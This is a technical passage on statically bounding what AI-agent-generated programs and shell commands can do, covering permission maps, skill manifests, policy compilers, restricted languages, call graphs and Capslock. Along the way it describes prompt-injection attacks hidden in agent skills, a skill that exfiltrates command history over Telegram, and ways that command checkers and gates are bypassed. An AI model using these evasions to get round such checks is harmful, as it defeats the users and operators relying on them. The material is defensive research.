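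PScout built its map from Android's source code instead, tracing back from each permission check to the functions that could lead to it. For the same version of Android it found 17,218 pairs of functions and permissions, mostly for undocumented functions that few apps use. The larger map therefore made little difference when Au and colleagues checked 1,260 apps for excess permissions. They found them in 543 apps with their own map and in 564 with Stowaway's.

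Every entry in a map built from tests comes from a real run, but the tests miss functions. A map built from source analysis misses far fewer but includes calls that can't happen, and Au and colleagues estimate that up to 7% of the entries their apps exercised were wrong. In a study of excess permissions, a gap in the map makes an app appear to request permissions it doesn't need. In a gate for generated programs, the same gap causes the gate to miss an operation, while a wrong extra entry only causes a false alarm. A gate should therefore start with a map built from source analysis and use tests to remove its worst errors.

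### Permissions for agents' skills

Many agents now load skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts for a particular kind of task. Anyone can publish a skill, as with apps, and *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) borrows Android's solution. Each skill comes with a manifest, a file that lists the capabilities it requests. Each entry says whether to allow a capability, deny it or ask the user, and can add limits such as "only inside the workspace". SkillGuard combines the manifest with the workspace's defaults and the user's approvals, checks each action as the agent attempts it, and denies anything that no rule allows.

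Pan and colleagues tested their list of permissions on 1,260 published skills and found that it covered 99.93% of the protected objects that the skills used, such as files and web pages. Protection against attacks was much weaker. When attackers hid instructions inside skills, SkillGuard cut their success rate from 35.3% to 20.7% for instructions that blended into the skill, and from 36.7% to 18.0% for obvious ones. A list of permissions can cover every object a skill uses and still be too coarse to separate good uses from bad ones. After analyzing the failures, Pan and colleagues concluded that SkillGuard needs finer permissions, especially lists of allowed values for the riskiest ones.

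Finer permissions also won't stop a dishonest author, who writes the skill's manifest and can declare every capability that an attack requires. Permission inference would find no excess, because the skill does use everything it declares. Its capabilities need to be compared with what the user asked for.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, make that comparison. Their example is a published skill called "deep-work", which is supposed to record periods of concentrated work and draw a chart of them. When a user asks for the past week's chart, the skill also instructs the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram, a messaging service, and to collect network settings and the history of typed commands for sending. For an action *a* and a user's request *p*, Wu and colleagues define excess privilege like this:

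excess(*a*, *p*) = privileged(*a*) and (not authorised(*a*, *p*) or unnecessary(*a*, *p*))

An action is unnecessary if the agent can complete the request without it. To test this, SkillScope maps the skill's instructions and code, finds suspicious actions, and has a language model write requests that would trigger them. It then runs the skill twice on each request, once as published and once with the suspicious action removed. A model compares the two runs and also judges whether the request authorised the action.

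By this test, 6,590 of 68,312 published skills, nearly 10%, had excess privileges. The figure isn't comparable with Android's 36%, because Stowaway counted permissions that an app never used, while SkillScope counts actions that a skill performs without needing to. For example, if the invoice program's author had declared network access, Stowaway's method would have found nothing wrong, since `log` uses the network. SkillScope's definition counts the call to `post` as excess, because the user never mentioned metrics and the total reaches the file without that call.

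SkillScope's verdicts are a model's judgements, not proofs. On 200 skills that researchers labelled by hand, it scored 94.53% on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. It can also rewrite a skill so that a doubtful action runs only when the request calls for it, which reduced excess actions by 88.56%. But the added condition is partly a plain-English instruction that the agent's own model has to follow. A stricter approach would set the program's permissions from the user's request before the model writes any code, and have a static checker enforce them.

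### Compiling written policies

Organisations usually write their rules in ordinary prose, such as "authenticate the user before any action". *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns such documents into rules for a gate, which allows or blocks each tool call as the agent works. A language model proposes candidate rules in five runs, choosing conditions from a fixed list. Ordinary code then checks every candidate against the tool descriptions, and a majority vote across the runs discards those that appeared too rarely.

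The checks found defects in 29 of 79 candidates for an airline's customer service and in 7 of 53 for a shop's. None of the candidates failed for naming tools that didn't exist. They named real tools and would have run, but wrongly:

- Eleven airline candidates applied to every tool and could not be narrowed to particular ones.
- Eight airline candidates depended on an argument that the tool does not take.
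- Five more airline candidates set a condition that no available tool could ever satisfy.
- The other five airline candidates demanded the customer's confirmation before actions that only look something up.
- Four of the shop's candidates blocked the very tools that authenticate a customer until the customer was authenticated, so no conversation could ever begin.

Ten airline rules and five shop rules remained after repairs, votes and the merging of duplicates. The checks were still needed when Yu and colleagues used a stronger, frontier model as the compiler, because one of its airline rules would have blocked all 14 tools.

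The surviving rules cut the share of record changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. Yu and colleagues measured these violations with a separate, handwritten set of rules. The airline agent made only a third as many changes because the gate blocked so many, but it did not complete fewer tasks.

The static checks missed other mistakes. In a trial with a telephone company's policy, the compiler turned the clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" into a ban on sending requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time anyone should send one. The checks accepted this rule because it was well formed. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations through the gate, where the rule blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs that had succeeded. The compiler can also leave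 out a clause. In the shop, 21 of the 40 remaining violations were of two clauses for which it had produced no rule.

An organisation-wide policy can restrict details that a single request leaves open, which a policy derived from that request may fail to do. On a set of banking tasks, Yu and colleagues compared NOMOS with Progent, a system that has a model write a policy for each request. Planted instructions succeeded in 5.6% of cases under Progent and in none under NOMOS. Most of Progent's failures came from requests such as paying the bill in a certain file. The user hadn't named an account, so the policy couldn't fix who should receive the money. The NOMOS rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. This stopped the thefts but also blocked the genuine bill, whose account number appeared only in the file. Yu and colleagues wrote the banking policy themselves,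 which makes this a favourable test for their system.

### The grant for the invoice program

The invoice program needs a map with only a few entries. In a small notation, the map and the grant could look like this:

```
map
  list_dir(path)           files.read(path)
  read_file(path)          files.read(path)
  write_file(path, text)   files.write(path)
  post(host, data)         network.send(host)
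  float, len, str, sum     none, for plain numbers, text and lists
  anything else            unknown

grant invoice-summary
  for      one program, written for this request
  issuer   the user
  allow    files.read   under "invoices/"
  allow    files.write  under "out/"
  deny     everything else
```

The `for` line specifies who holds the grant. Java's policies applied to classes of code and Android's to apps. Such code and apps stayed in use for years, so their permissions had to cover everything they might ever do. A script written for one request can have a grant for that request alone. The `issuer` line matters when a program fails the check, because the model that wrote the program must not be able to widen the grant. If the user wants the metrics after all, they can add `allow network.send to "metrics.example"`.

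Small errors in these few lines are enough to defeat a correct analysis:

| Error | What the checker does with the original program | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The map lists `post` under "none" | Computes {read, write} and accepts | The program contacts the metrics server |
| The map omits `post`, and its last line says "none" instead of "unknown" | Computes {read, write} and accepts | The same |
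| Someone copies `allow network.send` from another script's grant | Computes {read, write, network} and accepts | The same, although the program stays within its grant |
| The grant omits `files.write` | Rejects | The model may remove the line that saves the total, along with the call to `log` |

In each case the checker follows every call and compares the sets correctly. Better analysis would not help, so the policy needs tests of its own, like the replays that exposed the payment rule. A good start is to test two versions of the invoice program. The checker should reject the original and accept the one without `log(text)`. Any of the first three errors would make it accept the original, and the fourth would make it reject the other version.

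## Choosing a language the checker can read

A checker has to work out from a program's text which functions the program can call. The invoice program makes this easy because each call names its function. Suppose the model had ended `save` like this instead:

```python
    action = settings["after_save"]
    getattr(tools, action)(text)
```

`settings` comes from a file, and `getattr` looks up a function in the module `tools` by a name that appears nowhere in the program. The call could reach `post` or any other function in `tools`, so a sound analyser has to add the capabilities of every function in `tools` to the bound. A Python module also exposes the modules it imports, which makes the bound even larger.

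In a language without `getattr`, the model would have to write out the choices:

```python
    if settings["after_save"] == "notify":
        post("metrics.example", len(text))
    elif settings["after_save"] == "archive":
        write_file("out/archive.txt", text)
```

Now there are only two possible calls, and the analyser can also read the server's address and the file name. The same analyser can determine far more about the second version than about the first. The choice of language therefore limits how tight a bound can be, however good the analysis is.

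### Escape hatches and the responses to them

`getattr` is an escape hatch, a language feature that the analysis cannot follow. Most popular languages have several.

| Feature | Example in Python | What the checker cannot determine |
|---|---|---|
| Running text as code | `eval`, `exec` | What the code is, since it may not exist until the program runs |
| Reflection | `getattr` with a computed name | Which function or field the program uses |
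| Run-time imports | `importlib.import_module(name)` | Which library the code comes from |
| Changing library objects | Assigning a new function to `json.dumps` | Whether a name still refers to the function in the capability map |
| Native calls | `ctypes`, or a package written in C | What the machine code does, including to the program's own memory |

Escape hatches also undermine conclusions about code that doesn't use them. Mettler, Wagner and Close (2010), in *Joe-E*, give the example of a short Java class that keeps a log. Its only public method adds an entry, and the text of the log is in a private field. A reviewer still can't conclude from the class alone that no other code can delete entries, because reflection can switch off the protection on private fields and native code can ignore it. The reviewer would have to read the whole application to be sure. Joe-E is a restricted form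 of Java without these features, so reading the one class is enough.

When a program uses an escape hatch, the checker can reject the program, assume it may use any capability, or pass it to a sandbox. Rejection suits generated scripts because they seldom need escape hatches.

Adding every capability also leads to rejection when the grant is narrow. It is more useful when a person reads the result, as with Capslock's classes for reflection and native code, and can decide whether the package is worth the risk.

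A sandbox is the better choice when the task needs a feature the checker can't read, as when it relies on an image library written in C. The sandbox usually has to enclose the whole program, because native code can change the memory it shares with the rest of its process. A sound bound on the Python part would then no longer guarantee much.

The checker must not simply skip a language feature it cannot handle. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) audited 174 short Python programs that a model had written to control a steel rolling mill. One part of the audit translated each program into formulas for Z3, a theorem prover. When the translator reached code it could not handle, it kept the old values of the variables that the code changed. As a result, the audit "proved" for 63 programs that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction. After the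 researchers fixed the translator, the audit could not prove this for any of the 174 programs, and random tests found 13 that violated it.

### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

The designer of a restricted language can list either what programs must not use or what they may use. A list of forbidden features is short and leaves most of the language intact, but it allows anything the designer did not think of.

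ADsafe, a restricted JavaScript for advertisements on other people's web pages, shows how a list of forbidden names can fail. Its checker blocked property names known to be dangerous, such as `constructor`. However, all the strings on a web page share one set of methods, and the list's author cannot know what methods each site's own scripts will add to that set.

Finifter, Weinberger and Barth (2010), in *Preventing Capability Leaks in Secure JavaScript Subsets*, measured how often this mattered. They loaded 90 of the 100 most popular sites in the United States, excluding adult sites, and recorded which of each site's own methods an advertisement could reach. They found that 53 sites had added methods that ADsafe's list did not cover. On 33 of those sites, at least one added method would have let an approved advertisement take control of the page. An attacker could exploit even a harmless-looking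 method, such as one on people.com that returned the last few characters of a string.

Finifter and colleagues replaced the forbidden list with a rule that every property name in an advertisement must start with that advertisement's identifier. The advertisement can then reach only properties that someone has deliberately put under its identifier. They wrote a compiler that adds the identifiers and does not change code that already has them. Anyone in the chain of advertising companies can therefore check an advertisement by running it through the compiler and seeing whether the text changes.

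Only a list of permitted constructs can support a guarantee, because the soundness proof needs a rule for every construct the checker accepts. Such a list is finite, and the checker rejects any other construct until someone writes a rule for it. With a list of forbidden constructs, the proof would have to cover everything not on the list, including features that don't exist yet. For example, when Python 3.10 introduced the `match` statement, checkers built on Python's own parser began to receive a kind of syntax node that their developers had never considered. A forbidden list lets such a node through even though no rule covers it.

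The list has to cover names as well as syntax. A list that permits function calls is of little use unless the checker also limits which functions a program may call. Permitting whole libraries can allow too much. For example, NumPy is meant for numerical work, but `numpy.save` writes files.

Lists of permitted names can cause false alarms. Siboni and colleagues ran 29 checks on each program's syntax tree, including one for permitted names. In one series, the model began to define its own helper functions, and this check raised warnings because their names were not on its list. A better checker would have added names defined in the program to the list. Speed was no obstacle, since the full audit, including the proofs, took a median of 0.05 seconds per program.

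### What restricted languages take away

Several groups have built restricted forms of popular languages. Programmers can still use most of what they know, and most of a language model's training still applies. The latter matters because many of LACUNA's rejections were for ordinary mistakes in Scala.

| Language | Based on | What it removes or restricts | What users must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
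| Joe-E | Java | Native methods, most reflection, `finalize`, `finally`, changeable static fields, library functions that open resources by name | The list of permitted library functions |
| ADsafe | JavaScript | Global variables, `this`, `eval`, `with`, most computed property names | The ADsafe library and the surrounding page |
| Hardened JavaScript | JavaScript | Changes to built-in objects, access to the host's global variables, and by default the clock and random numbers | The objects that the host passes in |
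| Starlark | Python | `import`, `eval`, classes, exceptions, `while` loops, recursion, and all input and output except `print` | The functions that the host supplies |
| Safe Haskell | Haskell | Functions that hide effects, code that generates code, native functions declared to have no effects | Modules whose authors vouch for them |

All five languages close off ways around their own rules. In Haskell, a function's type normally shows whether it can interact with the outside world. But the standard library function `unsafePerformIO` runs such an interaction and returns the result as an ordinary value, so a function that deletes files could have the same type as one that adds numbers. *Safe Haskell* (Terei, Mazières and colleagues, 2012) describes an extension that closes this and other loopholes so that people can run untrusted code.

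Removing loopholes isn't enough if all code can access the machine by default. In ordinary Java, any code can create a `File` object from a path and then read or delete that file. Joe-E code must instead receive an object capability for the file, or for a folder that contains it, from the code that calls it. Starlark, Google's language for configuring software builds, has no file or network functions unless the host program adds them.

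The invoice program is nearly valid Starlark. The host would supply the four tools, and `total` would need a loop because Starlark has no `sum`. If the host left out `post`, the interpreter would report an undefined name before running any of the program, which gives the same result as the capability check. In standard Starlark, programs also always finish, because the language has neither recursion nor unlimited loops. Guaranteed termination doesn't make their behaviour decidable, as Rice's theorem for such programs shows.

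Shared data that programs can change is another problem, because code can use it to affect parts of the program that never called that code. Joe-E requires static fields, which all code can reach, to hold only data that cannot change. Hardened JavaScript freezes the built-in objects when it starts and deletes any of their properties that are not on a permitted list. It then runs each piece of untrusted code in a compartment with its own global variables. `eval` still works there, but the code it runs can access only what the compartment already had. Hardened JavaScript enforces most of these limits at run time, so the checker mainly has to examine what the host puts into the compartment.

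Some of Joe-E's restrictions are less obvious. It bans Java's `finally` blocks because they execute even after the program runs out of memory. An attacker could trigger that error while an object is half updated, then use the `finally` block to exploit the object's inconsistent state. Joe-E also requires exceptions to contain only immutable data. Otherwise an exception could carry an object capability out of the function that was supposed to keep it private, and nothing in that function's code would show this.

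ADsafe restricts how programs look up properties. It rejects `a[i]`, because `i` might hold a dangerous property name, but accepts `a[+i]`, because the plus sign turns any value into a number. The checker can therefore accept the lookup without determining the value of `i`. Crockford (2008), in *JSON, ADsafe, and Misty*, stressed that ADsafe checks programs without rewriting them, so they run at full speed.

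These languages still depend on manual review. Mettler and colleagues went through Java's library method by method to decide what Joe-E programs could use. They excluded `getParentFile`, which would let code with access to one file reach the top of the file system. They also excluded the constructor that opens a named file within a folder, because it accepts any path on the machine if no folder is given. Joe-E offers a wrapper that checks for the folder first. A security review of E, an earlier language, had found that its designers accidentally permitted several unsafe methods. Mettler and colleagues call the difficulty of reviewing libraries a substantial weakness of their approach.

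ADsafe's library had mistakes too. In *ADsafety* (2011), Politz, Eliopoulos and colleagues ran a type checker on its source code and found several bugs. Politz, Guha and Krishnamurthi followed up in *Typed-based verification of Web sandboxes* (2014). They showed that one of the intended properties did not hold, fixed the flaws they had found, and then proved the repaired version safe. The faults were in the trusted code that approved advertisements call, so they could have existed even if the checker for advertisements was perfect.

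Haskell's main compiler, GHC, lets programmers state this kind of trust explicitly. According to its *Safe Haskell* guide, the compiler checks modules marked "Safe". A module marked "Trustworthy" may use unsafe features internally, and the compiler relies on its author's claim that others can use it safely. Any author can add that mark, so a compiler option requires users to name the packages whose authors they trust.

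The guide also warns that Safe Haskell does not protect the machine during compilation, when a source file can make the compiler start other programs. A checker that compiles generated code should therefore set the compiler options itself and reject code that runs during compilation. Otherwise, the generated program may act before the check is finished.

Scala's safe mode and the restricted Python in CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, are recent examples of the same approach.

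### WebAssembly and its import list

WebAssembly gives a useful bound without a call graph. It is a compact, low-level format that browsers and servers can run, and compilers can produce it from C, Rust and many other languages. A WebAssembly program is called a module, and it has to list every function that it needs from outside. If someone compiled the invoice program to WebAssembly, the list might look like this:

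```
(import "agent" "list_dir"   (func (param i32 i32) (result i32)))
(import "agent" "read_file"  (func (param i32 i32) (result i32)))
(import "agent" "write_file" (func (param i32 i32 i32 i32)))
(import "agent" "post"       (func (param i32 i32 i32)))
```

The WebAssembly runtime validates a module before running it. The validator reads each function once, tracking the types of the values on a stack. The instruction `i32.add`, for example, needs two 32-bit integers on top of the stack and replaces them with one. Jumps can go only to marked places in the enclosing blocks. A direct call contains a number that must refer to one of the module's own functions or imports, and the values on the stack must match that function's parameters. If any instruction breaks a rule, the runtime rejects the whole module.

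WebAssembly instructions can calculate, change the module's own memory and variables, or call functions, but none can open a file or send data. A module can therefore affect the outside world only through what the host gives it, and the import list names all the outside functions it can call directly. If the host doesn't supply `post`, the module above cannot start.

An indirect call picks a function from a table while the program runs, and the runtime checks the function's type at that point. The table can hold only the module's own functions, its imports, and any functions that the host adds. If the host adds none and doesn't share a table with other modules, a checker can rely on the import list to identify every outside function the module can call. This holds even if a memory bug makes a C program compiled to WebAssembly overwrite its own data and call the wrong function, because that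 function must still be one the module defines or imports.

The bound can be very coarse, though. Many modules use WASI, a standard set of imports for files, clocks and similar services. In its first widely used version, modules call the same function, `path_open`, to open a file for reading or for writing, so the import list does not show whether a module will read files, write them or both. The list may also include functions that the module never calls.

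The bigger problem is that agents mostly write Python or JavaScript. To run Python in WebAssembly, the host usually loads a Python interpreter compiled to a module. The import list then belongs to the interpreter, so it limits what any script can do but is the same for every script, including the original invoice program and the version without `log`. Telling those two apart requires analysing the script itself, or giving the interpreter a different set of imports for each grant.

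### Shell commands

Coding agents also run shell commands to search files, install packages and start tests, and a shell is close to the worst case for a checker. Almost every command starts another program, which has its own rules for options and whose code the checker usually hasn't analyzed. Before running a command, the shell also fills in variables, file patterns and the output of other commands. The checker and the shell can parse the same text differently, so a command the checker approves may still do something it didn't predict.

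The invoice task fits on one line:

```sh
cat invoices/* | paste -sd+ - | bc > out/summary.txt
```

`cat` outputs the amounts, `paste` joins them with plus signs, and `bc` computes the sum. The `>` sends the result to a file. A parser can split the line into three commands and a redirection, but a checker also needs a description of what each part does. A checker that read only the command names would miss the file write, which comes from the redirection.

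*Sema Code* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs a line without further checks only if the first word of every command in it is on a permitted list. Otherwise a language model looks for signs of an attack, and the system may then ask the user. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model will miss some attacks. The list is also coarse, because it treats `git status`, which only reports on a project, the same as `git push`, which sends the project's code to a server.

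Other agents use longer prefixes. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, compares the first few words of a command with its rules to decide whether to allow the command, forbid it or ask the user. The rules are written in Starlark and can include their own tests. A rule for `git status` can list `git status --short` as a command it must match and `git push` as one it must not. Codex checks these examples when it loads the rule, so it catches some mistakes before the rule is used.

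OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, parses each command into a syntax tree, with separate grammars for the Bash and PowerShell shells. If it needs permission, it shows the user the exact command. If the user chooses "always allow", OpenCode uses a table of about 130 command prefixes, which a language model generated, to determine how much to allow in future. The table gives the number of words that identify each kind of command, such as two for `git` and three for `npm run`. Approving one `git commit` therefore allows later commits but not `git push`. If the entry for `npm run` were two, approving a project's tests would also approve its deployment script.

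OpenCode also works out which files a command's arguments refer to and asks the user before touching anything outside the project. Inside the project, it allows almost everything by default. When no user is present, it refuses any command it would have asked about.

Even an exact prefix does not bound what a command can do. `git commit` can run hooks, which are programs stored with the project, and `make` runs whatever commands the project's Makefile contains. The agent may have just edited those files. In a capability map, both commands would belong in the class for starting arbitrary programs, and a narrow grant would exclude them. Excluding them would make a coding agent nearly useless, so harnesses accept the risk or use a sandbox as well. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex and Gemini CLI have sandboxes built on the operating system's controls and that Claude Code offers one as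 an option, while OpenCode relies on its permission rules alone.

### Scoring commands with CARE

Some checkers estimate how dangerous a command is instead of trying to bound it. CARE, a system that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built for this purpose, examines each command just before the shell receives it. It puts the command into a standard form without running anything and parses it into a syntax tree. It then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1:

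- **Meaning:** what kind of command it is, from harmless reading to destroying data, with extra points for risky options.
- **Path:** which files it touches and how. Reading a system file scores low and writing to one scores high, but any access to a file of secrets scores high.
- **Pattern:** whether it matches any of 139 rules, most of them from public catalogues of attack techniques.
- **Structure:** whether its syntax has suspicious features, such as unusual nesting.

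The total is 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure. CARE allows commands that score below 0.15 and blocks those that score 0.35 or more. For scores in between, it blocks the command if one piece of evidence is strong enough, such as a write to a protected file. Otherwise, it uses a language model to classify the command. In one example, a command set up another program to start when the shell closed. It scored 0.6 for meaning and zero for everything else, for a total of 0.18. The model classified it as dangerous, and CARE blocked it.

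Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 220 dangerous commands and 329 safe ones. It caught 75.91% of the dangerous commands and blocked three of the safe ones (0.91%). Its F1 score was 85.64%, compared with 73.09% for a language model that judged every command. CARE took 2.32 milliseconds per command on average because it consulted the model for only 23 of the 549. On 300 harmless tasks, agents completed 57.00% with CARE and 57.33% without it.

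Most of the accuracy came from knowledge about commands. Removing the meaning score lowered F1 from 84.99% to 58.31% for the version that never uses a model, while removing the structure score and the syntax tree lowered F1 by only 1.79 points. A checker can find where each command begins and ends by parsing, but someone still has to supply a table of what the commands do.

CARE missed 53 of the 220 dangerous commands, nearly a quarter. Liu and colleagues estimate that if 100 of every 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would let through about 24 of them and block about 90 safe ones. Lowering the first threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 would raise detection to 96.82%, but in the version without a model it would also block 23.10% of safe commands. CARE is a good detector, but like a bug scanner, it looks for signs of danger and allows commands that show too few of them, so its approval proves nothing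 about what a command can do.

CARE's language model made its results worse in one test. Liu and colleagues had an agent write 600 commands for harmful tasks and ran them in an isolated container. With no protection, 74.83% succeeded. CARE cut this to 37.33% without its language model but only to 52.50% with it, because the model approved commands that the fixed rules had flagged. The same model had written the attack commands, which may explain part of the effect. A command checker could follow ACaM's principle and let the model block commands but never approve ones that the rules had flagged, though this would cause more false alarms.

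CARE also checks each command separately. One command might download a file, a second make it executable and a third run it, and each could look acceptable by itself. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend using CARE alongside a sandbox.

Many tasks don't need a shell. An agent that adds up invoices can do the job with `list_dir`, `read_file` and `write_file`, called from a restricted language. Its owner can grant shell access only for tasks such as building software, where the agent has to run programs that no one has analysed.

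## Computing which operations a program can reach

The hard part of computing a bound is building a call graph that leaves out no calls. Combining that graph with a capability map then takes only a short calculation.

### Adding up capabilities

The analyser first labels each function with the capabilities it uses directly. It then adds the capabilities of every function that this one may call, and repeats the step until nothing changes. If *D*(*f*) is the set that *f* uses directly, the result is the smallest collection of sets for which this holds for every function:

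*B*(*f*) = *D*(*f*) ∪ the union of *B*(*g*) over every function *g* that *f* may call

The table shows the calculation for the invoice program. `main` stands for the last line, which is outside any function. Each round uses the sets from the previous round.

| Function | Calls | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `load` | none | {read} | {read} | {read} | {read} |
| `total` | none | {} | {} | {} | {} |
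| `save` | `log` | {write} | {write, network} | {write, network} | {write, network} |
| `log` | none | {network} | {network} | {network} | {network} |
| `main` | `load`, `total`, `save` | {} | {read, write} | {read, write, network} | {read, write, network} |

Network access takes two rounds to reach `main`, because `save` has to pick it up from `log` first. If the analyser stopped after round 1, the bound would be {read, write} and the checker would wrongly accept the program. Round 3 changes nothing, so the calculation is finished. The checker rejects the program because the bound includes network access.

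The calculation always finishes because the sets only grow, and with five functions and three capabilities, the analyser can make at most 15 additions. The method also handles functions that call each other. If `log` called `save` again after a failed upload, the analyser couldn't complete one before the other, but the same rounds would give both of them {write, network}.

### Working out what a call refers to

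Every call in the invoice program names its function. In larger programs, the function often depends on a value. Suppose the model had written a class for each place where a result can go, keeping `load` and `total` as they were:

```python
class Output:
    pass

class FileOut(Output):
    def send(self, text):
        write_file("out/summary.txt", text)

class NetOut(Output):
    def send(self, text):
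        post("metrics.example", len(text))

class MailOut(Output):
    def send(self, text):
        run_program("mail", text)

def save(dest: Output, value):
    dest.send(str(value))

spare = NetOut()
save(FileOut(), total(load()))
```

The call `dest.send` could refer to any of three methods, depending on the object in `dest`. Analysers have several ways to narrow this down:

- Class hierarchy analysis uses only the declared classes. `dest` is an `Output`, so the call may reach `send` in any class derived from `Output`.
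- Rapid type analysis leaves out classes that the program never creates an object of. Nothing here creates a `MailOut`.
- Points-to analysis follows each object from the place where the program creates it to the variables that may hold it. The `NetOut` object goes into `spare` and never reaches `dest`.

| Method | What `dest.send` may call | Bound for the program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class hierarchy | `FileOut`, `NetOut`, `MailOut` | {read, write, network, start programs} | Rejected |
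| Rapid type | `FileOut`, `NetOut` | {read, write, network} | Rejected |
| Points-to | `FileOut` | {read, write} | Accepted |

All three bounds are sound. The program only reads and writes files, so the two rejections are false alarms. In Java, the compiler guarantees that `dest` holds an `Output`. Python ignores type declarations when it runs a program, so a sound class hierarchy analysis for Python would have to consider every class with a method called `send`.

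Rapid type analysis has to build the call graph incrementally. Each new call can make another function reachable, and that function may create objects of further classes, which adds possible targets to earlier calls. Go's implementation repeats this until nothing changes. It took about 2.1 seconds on one of Go's own tools, compared with about 5.4 seconds for points-to analysis. The difference hardly matters for a 20-line script, so a checker for agents can use points-to analysis, which is more precise.

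Go's developers also offer variable type analysis, which tracks the types that can reach each variable but does not distinguish objects of the same type. According to the package documentation (Go, 2024), it overestimates the set of types and functions that a variable can hold. The analysis refines a rougher call graph, such as one from class hierarchy analysis. According to a comment in Go's source code, the result is sound if the initial graph is sound, except where programs use reflection or `unsafe`.

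Programs can also pass functions around as values. Here `save` receives the function that it should call afterwards:

```python
def save(value, after):
    text = str(value)
    write_file("out/summary.txt", text)
    after(text)

save(total(load()), log)
```

The program never calls `log` by name, so an analyser that only looked for `log(...)` would miss the network access. *PyCG* (Salis, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes an analyser for Python that handles this case. PyCG builds an assignment graph, which records what each variable and parameter may refer to. Passing `log` as the second argument counts as assigning it to `after`, so PyCG resolves `after(text)` to `log`. PyCG goes through the program repeatedly until the assignment graph stops changing, then builds the call graph.

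PyCG does not account for conditions or loops. If one line passed `log` and another passed `archive`, it would list both as possible targets of `after(text)`. It does distinguish methods with the same name in different classes, which some earlier JavaScript analysers did not.

### Calls that the analyser cannot resolve

None of these methods can resolve the earlier call `getattr(tools, action)(text)`, whose target depends on a file. If a sound analyser therefore gives `save` every capability, `main` gets every capability too, because it calls `save`. `load` and `total` keep their small sets, but this doesn't affect the check, which compares the grant with the set for `main`.

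Adding only the class "unknown" leads to the same rejection, and the checker can report the exact line it could not follow, so the model can rewrite that line.

Soundy analysers leave such calls out of the graph instead. According to its *data flow overview*, Semgrep ignores what functions like `eval` do to a program's state and makes "reasonable" assumptions rather than worst-case ones. By contrast, cargo-caps, a capability analyser for Rust, has a rule in its source code on Docs.rs that assigns a high capability to code the tool could not analyse.

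### Capslock

Capslock applies this calculation to published Go packages. According to Capslock's *Know what your dependencies can do*, the tool builds the call graph with variable type analysis and looks for paths from a package's functions to privileged functions in Go's standard library. By default, it produces one entry for each combination of function and capability, with one example path, according to its documentation. A function with ten routes to the network therefore gets one network entry.

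The example paths are often more useful than the list of capabilities. Google's *Examples* runs Capslock on Capslock's own code and finds that it can start other programs. The path leads from Capslock's `main` through a library that loads Go packages to the standard function for running a command, as expected, because the library runs Go's own tools to find the source files. The path for another capability, general operating-system access, goes through the code that runs Go's tools and ends at a function for killing a process. Google's page attributes this capability to a data-format library called protobuf, but the path never passes through that library.

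Google also tested code from an August 2022 attack in which someone cloned thousands of GitHub repositories and added a hidden function to the copies. The function uploaded the machine's environment variables, which often include passwords, and ran whatever commands the server sent back. Capslock reported eight classes for it, including network access and starting programs. It also reported file access, presumably because the function calls library functions that can open files, although the function doesn't open any itself.

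Some of Capslock's classes mark code that it can't follow. For call paths marked UNANALYZED, the `-noisy` option lists the capabilities they might have, though some of those will be spurious, according to Capslock's user guide. Most uses of reflection only read the fields of a value. Capslock leaves out the uses it can show to be harmless and marks the rest REFLECT, because reflection can also call any function. Most code marked UNSAFE_POINTER does something simple, but such pointers can overwrite the program's own code.

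Google's *Caveats* describes how Capslock handles other difficult cases. The last column of the table shows how each one affects a gate that rejects every class outside the grant.

| Case | What Capslock does | Consequence for a gate |
|---|---|---|
| A branch that never runs | Assumes that it might | False alarm |
| A method call on a value of uncertain type | Includes every type the value might have, even if some never occur on that path | False alarm |
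| C code, assembly, or functions linked in by a special directive | Reports CGO or ARBITRARY_EXECUTION | Rejection |
| Running another program or loading a plug-in | Reports a capability without looking inside the other program | Rejection |
| Two threads changing certain variables at the same time | Reports nothing | Possible miss |
| Files meant for another operating system or build option | Skips them unless the user selects that build | Possible miss, if the program is built differently |

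Threads can break the bound. When two threads write to the same variable without coordinating, Go can end up with a value whose recorded type doesn't match its contents, and the program may then do anything. An attacker could exploit this without using `unsafe`. A gate could prevent this by accepting only single-threaded programs, which is a minor restriction for short scripts.

### Reading the figures for a text library

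Google runs Capslock on public Go packages and publishes the results on deps.dev, a website about open-source software. *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev*, by McClintock and Dethridge, reports that fewer than 2% of package updates add a capability. An addition is therefore rare enough to justify a closer look. The paper also reports that 9% of Go packages can start other programs through a dependency. Another tool, depcaps, compares Capslock's results with a list of capabilities accepted for all dependencies or for each one individually. A gate for agents would perform the same test, *B* ⊆ *G*.

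Some of the published figures look alarming. deps.dev's *golang.org/x/text* covers an April 2024 pre-release version of a library for handling text in different languages. Such a library should hardly need to access the network or start programs, but deps.dev lists 56 direct and 45 indirect entries for network access, and 10 direct and 12 indirect entries for starting programs.

The deps.dev API documentation defines the direct count as calls from the package straight to a capability and the indirect count as calls that go through another package, but elsewhere on the page describes both as counts of call paths. Since Capslock by default gives one path for each combination of function and capability, the 56 and 45 most likely count functions with some path to a network operation. They do not count connections, and some of these functions may never open one.

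The counts also cover the whole module, including parts that most applications never use. Its `internal/gen` package, which downloads Unicode data when the library's developers rebuild its tables, probably accounts for some of the network entries. Others may be false alarms from method calls. A function that writes text to any destination it receives can appear to use the network if one possible destination is a network connection.

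The table on deps.dev does not name the functions, so finding them requires running Capslock and looking at the paths. It's best to do this for the package that an application actually imports. Google's *Caveats* demonstrates this with `golang.org/x/text/width`, one of this library's packages.

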